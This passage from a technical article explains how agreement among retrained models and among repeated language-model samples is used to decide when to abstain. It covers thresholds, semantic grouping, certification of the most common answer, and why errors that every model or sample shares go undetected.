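The 36 errors in the last row are shared by every model. The next table shows which errors remain as the developer raises κ.

| κ | Cases that get a label | Unstable errors left | Shared errors left | Error rate among labeled cases |
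|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 97 | 36 | 13.3% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 52 | 36 | 9.8% |
| 0.75 | 800 | 24 | 36 | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 9 | 36 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 36 | 6.0% |

The first increase in κ, from 0.5 to 0.6, sends 100 cases to reviewers and catches 45 errors. The last increase also sends 100 cases but catches only nine errors. No value of κ brings the error rate below 6%, because the strictest possible rule is to require unanimity.

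The error rate can even rise when the threshold κ is raised from 0.9 to 1. If only two of the 100 cases at 95% agreement had wrong labels, the error rate would be 5.4% at κ = 0.9 and 6.0% at κ = 1, because the stricter threshold would remove 98 correct predictions and two wrong ones while keeping all the shared errors.

This is compatible with the error rate of close to 40% on the Old Adult cases that simple ensembling rejected. A threshold can be very good at finding unreliable predictions and still provide little information about the accuracy of the predictions it keeps.

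### Small changes to the input

Banerjee and colleagues add a second test of stability, which examines how each model responds to small changes in the input. For a two-label task, their measure is

consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average change in score

The first term is the ensemble's margin, the distance between the models' average score and the cutoff. The second is how far small changes to the input move each model's score in either direction, averaged over many changes and all the models. If the cutoff is 0.50 and three models give an applicant scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the margin is 0.35. If small changes to the input move the scores by 0.05 on average, consistency is 0.30. If they move the scores by 0.25, consistency is 0.10, although the models agree equally well on the original input. The system returns a label if consistency reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise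 sends the case to an expert.

They tested this on language models that classify text. BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small models, judged whether pairs of sentences had the same meaning, and BERT also judged whether film reviews were positive. T0 classified bank-marketing and Adult income records written out as text. They made the small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, not to the words themselves. For each combination of model and task, they kept 100 fine-tuned models of similar accuracy as a reference set and drew smaller ensembles from it 500 times.

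The next table adds up their detailed results. Missed errors are the share of all test cases in which the system returned a wrong label without sending the case to an expert.

| Task and model | Cases sent to experts (1 / 10 / 100 models) | Missed errors (1 / 10 / 100 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 21% / 31% / 38% | 6.8% / 2.9% / 1.7% |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 16% / 22% / 26% | 6.1% / 3.2% / 2.7% |
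| Film reviews, BERT | 15% / 19% / 24% | 3.2% / 2.1% / 1.3% |
| Bank marketing, T0 | 24% / 26% / 36% | 10.2% / 8.2% / 5.4% |
| Adult income, T0 | 25% / 28% / 35% | 8.6% / 6.6% / 5.0% |

Using ten models instead of one reduced missed errors in every row, by more than half for BERT on sentence pairs but by only about a fifth for bank marketing. In the detailed results, the share of cases sent to experts rose with the number of models in all five settings, although one passage of the paper says it fell. Part of the difference between ten and 100 models comes from the threshold, which the researchers set 0.01 lower for the smaller ensembles.

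The method doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. On the bank-marketing task, the full set of 100 models sent more than a third of cases to experts but still let through about 29% of its errors. Banerjee and colleagues call errors unavoidable if both the small ensemble and the full set let them through, and acknowledge that models may agree and still all be wrong. Small changes to the input can show that a case is close to the point where the models would change their answer, but if a case is far from that point and on the wrong side of it, every model will keep giving the same wrong label.

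It is also unclear how much the second term contributes. With ten BERT models on sentence pairs, the full measure had a rank correlation of 0.893 with pairwise disagreement in the reference set, compared with 0.884 for the margin alone. These correlations are with disagreement rather than error, and the paper doesn't compare how many errors each measure would miss if both sent the same number of cases to experts.

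### Looking for shared errors

Comparing different kinds of model can expose some errors that retraining one kind would not. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched between a smaller and a larger network, 5.2% of chest X-ray cases and 30.8% of breast ultrasounds changed between unanimous and contested. All the smaller networks had got some of these cases wrong, and the switch made those errors detectable. It also made some unanimously correct cases contested.

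Nikolaou uses this idea to estimate a training procedure's bias without labels. The method takes a majority vote among the main predictions of several different procedures, and estimates each one's bias as the share of cases where its main prediction differs from the vote. The vote misses the best label at most twice as often as the main predictions do on average. If five procedures each miss it on 10% of cases, the vote misses it on at most 20%, and never if no more than two procedures miss it on the same case. But the method can't detect an error that all five share, and they are likely to share errors if they learned from the same mistaken records.

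Those errors show up only when someone checks the predictions against the truth, and a system that refers only contested cases for review leaves the unanimous ones unchecked. A developer can instead draw a random sample of unanimous cases and have experts label them or wait for the outcomes. If 300 sampled cases contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among unanimous cases is below 1%. If they contain 18 errors, the estimated error rate is 6%, as in the example above.

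## Does the criterion carry over to repeated answers from one language model?

Self-consistency decoding, the language-model method with a similar name, samples several answers to a question from one trained model and returns the most common one. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so its reasoning and final answer can change from run to run. A setting called the temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely next token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time.

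Self-consistency decoding is a majority vote over a model's sampled answers. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Feng, Alonso and colleagues, describes it as an estimate of the mode, the answer the model is most likely to give. The mode is the main prediction under 0-1 loss, with samples in place of retrained models. The method therefore relies on the main prediction, which Cooper and colleagues avoid using as a reference. In its basic form, it also never abstains.

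Self-consistency, which picks the most common of a model's repeated answers, is meant to raise accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote among 40 answers raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The vote can work even when most single answers are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the other 70% of its answers are spread over many different wrong ones, the right answer still wins the vote.

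### What repeated samples leave out

Repeated samples show how much one model's answers vary, but not how much the answer depends on which model the developer trained. Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to approve a loan. Half of the models that its training process could produce answer "yes" 95% of the time, and the other half answer "no" 95% of the time. Two samples from the same model agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Samples from two separately trained models agree only half the time. At temperature zero, samples from one model would always agree, even if retraining could change the answer.

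On average over the possible models, two samples from one model agree at least as often as samples from two separately trained models. The difference equals the variance across models of each answer's probability, summed over the answers. In the example, it is 2 × 0.45², or 0.405. If every possible model answers "yes" 60% of the time, two samples agree 52% of the time whether or not they come from the same model, so the difference is zero.

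High agreement among samples is therefore weak evidence that a retrained model would make the same decision. To test whether it would, researchers need separately trained models, such as the fine-tuned copies that Gomez et al. and Banerjee et al. compared.

### Three ways to measure agreement

A developer can still have the model abstain when agreement among its samples falls below a threshold. The developer can measure agreement as the share of samples that give the most common answer. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) defines "self-consistency error" as one minus this share, which is the same quantity as Domingos's variance. The developer can also count how many samples match a single reference answer, often the one from greedy decoding, or calculate the fraction of all pairs of samples that agree.

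Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving the year 1912 six times and 1908, 1910, 1915 and 1921 once each. Its greedy answer, used as the reference, is also 1912. The top answer's share and the share of answers matching the reference are both 0.6, but only 15 of the 45 pairs of answers agree, a share of 0.33. The table compares this question with two others.

| Ten sampled answers | Greedy answer | Share of the top answer | Match with the greedy answer | Pairs that agree |
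|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 six times, four other dates once each | 1912 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Oslo five times, Bergen five times | Oslo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 48 seven times, 36 three times | 36 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.53 |

The three measures rank the three questions differently. With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers all three questions if it uses the top answer's share, only the first two if it uses the match with the greedy answer, and only the last if it uses the pairwise measure.

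The greedy answer can differ from the most common one because greedy decoding chooses the most likely token at each step, not the most likely final answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) note in *Certified Self-Consistency* that greedy decoding often commits the model early to one line of reasoning, which may be wrong.

The best measure depends on what the system returns. If it returns the greedy answer, the best measure is how many samples give that same answer. As with classifiers, the top share suits a system that returns the winner of a vote, and the pairwise measure suits one that returns a single sample.

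### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matches is simple when the answer is a number or a letter. With free text, "Oslo", "It's Oslo" and "The capital is Oslo" would count as three different answers, so ten samples that all mean the same thing could have no matching pairs. Researchers therefore group the answers by meaning before they count them.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use a separate language model to test whether one statement follows from another. Two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other. "Oslo, in Norway" implies "Oslo", but "Oslo" alone may not imply "Oslo, in Norway", so an answer with an extra detail can be grouped separately. The measured agreement therefore depends partly on how strict this test is.

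Semantic entropy is a common measure for grouped answers. It is zero when all the samples fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups. It ranks the three questions above in the same order as the pairwise measure does.

For open-ended questions, *The Hot Mess of AI* uses a method that doesn't require grouping the answers. The method converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the squared distances from the mean vector. This average is exactly half the average squared distance between two answers drawn at random (with replacement), so with this measure of distance, comparing answers with a central reference gives the same ranking as comparing them in pairs.

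### How well does agreement predict correctness?

Agreement among samples can be a better guide to correctness than a model's stated confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the two on factual and mathematical questions, using five versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it starts to answer. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

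| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of the internal state | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave every question a 28% chance would score 0.202. Resolution measures how well a signal separates the questions the models get right from those they get wrong. Agreement was worse calibrated than stated confidence, but it had twice the resolution, which outweighed the difference in calibration.

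Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated, but their data did not support this. Stated confidence did well on calibration mainly because, after adjustment, nearly every rating was close to the average accuracy. Before adjustment, 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher out of 100. When the models could pass on these same questions, with a penalty for wrong answers, they passed on 27% of them.

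Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, sorted cases by an even simpler measure, the number of distinct labels given by five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Each copy had a different example in its prompt and a different random seed. They rated 1,000 restaurant reviews from one to five stars. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Distinct labels among the five | Reviews | F1 score of the combined rating | Possible share of pairs that agree |
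|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 0.938 | 1 |
| 2 | 328 | 0.756 | 0.4 or 0.6 |
| 3 | 427 | 0.684 | 0.2 or 0.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.550 | 0.1 |

With five votes, counting distinct labels never contradicts the pairwise measure, although it is less precise. It can with ten votes, because an 8–1–1 vote has more distinct labels than a 5–5 vote, but also a higher share of agreeing pairs (62% compared with 44%).

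Niimi's results show that unanimous ratings were more accurate, but we can infer little about retraining from how rarely the ratings were unanimous. With one of the five prompts, the model gave the right rating only 27.5% of the time, and leaving that prompt out could only have increased the number of unanimous reviews. Niimi also combined the ratings by taking the median instead of a vote. For ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the median is 3, which appears only once.

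### When the most common answer is wrong

On harder questions, agreement can be a much poorer guide. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level, four-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, are small and got most of the questions wrong.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
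| Accuracy of a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of the vote on the questions with most agreement | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions because the model's most likely answer was wrong, and adding more votes makes that answer more likely to win. Average accuracy still rose because the gains on the other questions were larger. The count of questions with lower accuracy includes those with very small losses. If a model answers a question correctly in 2% of samples, voting reduces its chance of success to almost zero, which makes little difference to users.

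Bahuguna concludes that agreement fails as a signal on these questions. For Qwen, that is too strong if agreement is used to decide when to abstain. Accuracy was about 16 points above average on the questions with the most agreement, so a system that answered only those would make fewer errors per answer, though it would still be wrong almost half the time. For Llama, high agreement did not help at all, but the evidence comes from few questions. Of the 151 questions Bahuguna reserved for confirming the results, only 21 fell into Llama's highest-agreement group, and the majority vote was right on three of them.

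Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepts the most common answer among eight samples if it makes up at least 75% of them, and otherwise draws 64. Its accuracy was almost identical to that of always drawing 64, and it used 29% to 37% fewer samples. The rule always returns an answer, so this experiment doesn't test abstention.

The probability that the model assigns to its final answer cannot replace repeated samples. When a Qwen sample's answer differed from the most common one, the model typically still gave its chosen letter at least 700 million times the probability of the next-best letter. The model had already written out its reasoning by then, and the letter followed from it. Bahuguna found that, within a question, these probabilities did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

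### Errors that every sample repeats

No agreement threshold can catch an error that a model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors on which their samples varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

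A model that gives the same answer in 15 samples could still give a different one in the next. If it gave the same wrong answer in 95% of samples, all 15 would agree on that answer about 46% of the time. More samples or a higher temperature would expose some of these errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors. The definition of repeated errors almost guarantees these low scores, since a wrong answer with no variation can't look less stable than a right one. Probes of the model's internal state did better on repeated errors, scoring 0.69 to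 0.86, but still worse than they did on errors that varied.

A second model can help detect errors that one model repeats. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated one, though part of this difference may be because the Llama model is five times larger. Adding a probe of another model's internal state improved detection of repeated errors in every setting tested.

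### Certifying the most common answer

Several methods guarantee, with a chosen error rate, that a vote has found the model's most likely answer. They resemble the binomial test in selective ensembles, except that they apply to samples from one model. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give a number of samples that is always enough:

samples needed = (2 ÷ δ²) × ln((k − 1) ÷ ε)

Here δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, k is the number of possible answers and ε is the accepted chance of error. With four possible answers and ε = 0.05, a gap of 50 percentage points requires 33 samples and a gap of 10 points requires 819.

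Since nobody knows the gap in advance, it is more efficient to sample until the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test isn't valid for this, because a developer who repeated a 5% test after every sample would eventually find a significant difference even between two equally likely answers.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a form of betting. The developer first picks a target answer, without looking at the samples that will test it, and starts with a stake of 1. The stake grows by, for example, half each time the target comes up, and halves each time the closest rival comes up. If the target is no more likely than a given rival, the chance that a stake against that rival ever reaches 60 is at most one in 60. CITE requires a stake of 60 for a total error rate of 5%. Twelve samples of the target and one of the rival would be enough (1.5¹² × 0.5 = 64.9).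 The full method combines several bet sizes and also checks that no unseen answer could be more likely than the target.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule is stricter because the leading answer must be more likely than the runner-up and also more likely than all the remaining answers combined. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) requires an absolute majority. The table shows which distributions each rule could certify with enough samples.

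| Probabilities of the answers | Most likely answer (CITE) | Leader beats runner-up and the rest combined | Absolute majority | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, and sixteen others at 5% | Yes | No | No | 8% |
| 40%, 35%, and 25 others at 1% | Yes | Yes | No | 28.5% |
| 60%, 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 52% |

All three distributions would fail an agreement threshold of 0.75, so these guarantees, like the binomial test, can't replace the threshold.

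The number of samples needed varies widely with the task. On a set of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified the target for Qwen3-30B in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. Certification was much harder on olympiad-level science questions, where another model gave about 250 different answers per question. With a limit of 1,024 samples, CITE certified about twice as many answers on these questions as Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's rule did.

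None of these guarantees concerns correctness, as Ota and colleagues state. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan set ε at 0.1 and allowed up to 100 samples per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 75, and its vote was right on 62.2% of the problems. According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), voting errors fall exponentially with the number of samples, provided that the correct answer is also the model's most likely one.

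Developers can also train a model to answer more consistently. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer concentrates its probability on that answer, whether or not it is correct. In their experiment, a related reward raised the accuracy of the majority vote on MATH-500 to 85.6%. But on any question where the most likely answer stays wrong, this training makes the model repeat the error more often, which makes it harder to detect by checking whether the answers agree.

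### One question or the whole model?

Guarantees of this kind assume that the samples are independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) shows that when samples share something, such as the opening steps of their reasoning, more samples reveal which answer the model favours given that opening, but not which it would favour given other openings.

The same problem arises when a developer uses certificates for single questions to claim that a model is reliable on a whole task. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM8K and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On GSM8K, the leading answer had an average probability of about 98%, so the distinction made no practical difference. On AIME, the average was about 42%. A test of single questions still certified a majority answer on 24% of the questions, while a test that combined evidence across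 questions certified nothing. The single-question certificates may be right individually, but they don't show that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME.

Drawing more samples per question can't close this gap. Two answers to the same AIME question had a correlation of 0.48, so even unlimited samples from one question give only as much information about the average as one answer to each of roughly two questions. Likewise, more samples from one model can't substitute for retraining it, because they all share the same trained parameters.

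### The main prediction in current research

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses a main prediction to study how language models fail. It keeps the trained model fixed and collects at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, it also varies the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance in the answers comes from both the prompt and the sampling, but not from retraining. Under 0-1 loss, it follows Domingos and uses the most common answer as the main prediction.

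The 0-1 version makes it hard to measure what share of a model's total error comes from variance, because average bias and average variance don't always add up to average error. Suppose there are two questions with two answer choices each. On the first, the most common answer is right and 20% of samples differ from it, so the error is 20%. On the second, the most common answer is wrong and 20% of samples differ from it, so the error is 80%. The average bias is 50% and the average variance is 20%, which add up to 70%, but the average error is only 50%. The sum is too high because variance reduces the error on the second question instead of adding to it.

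The paper gives the multiplier on variance as either 1 or −1, but this is too simple when there are more than two choices. If the most common answer is wrong, other answers reduce the error only when they are right. For example, if a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right one 20% and two other wrong ones 15% each, the variance is 50%. Subtracting all of it from the bias of 100% would give an error of 50%, but the true error is 80%.

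For 0-1 loss, the researchers therefore report bias and variance separately and don't calculate variance's share of the error. Their main results use a different loss, based on the probabilities of the answers, for which bias and variance add up to the error. Pairwise disagreement doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can average it over questions without making it add up to the error.

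With the probability-based measure, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Averaging the probabilities from several samples of OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA reduced variance in proportion to the number of samples but did not change bias.
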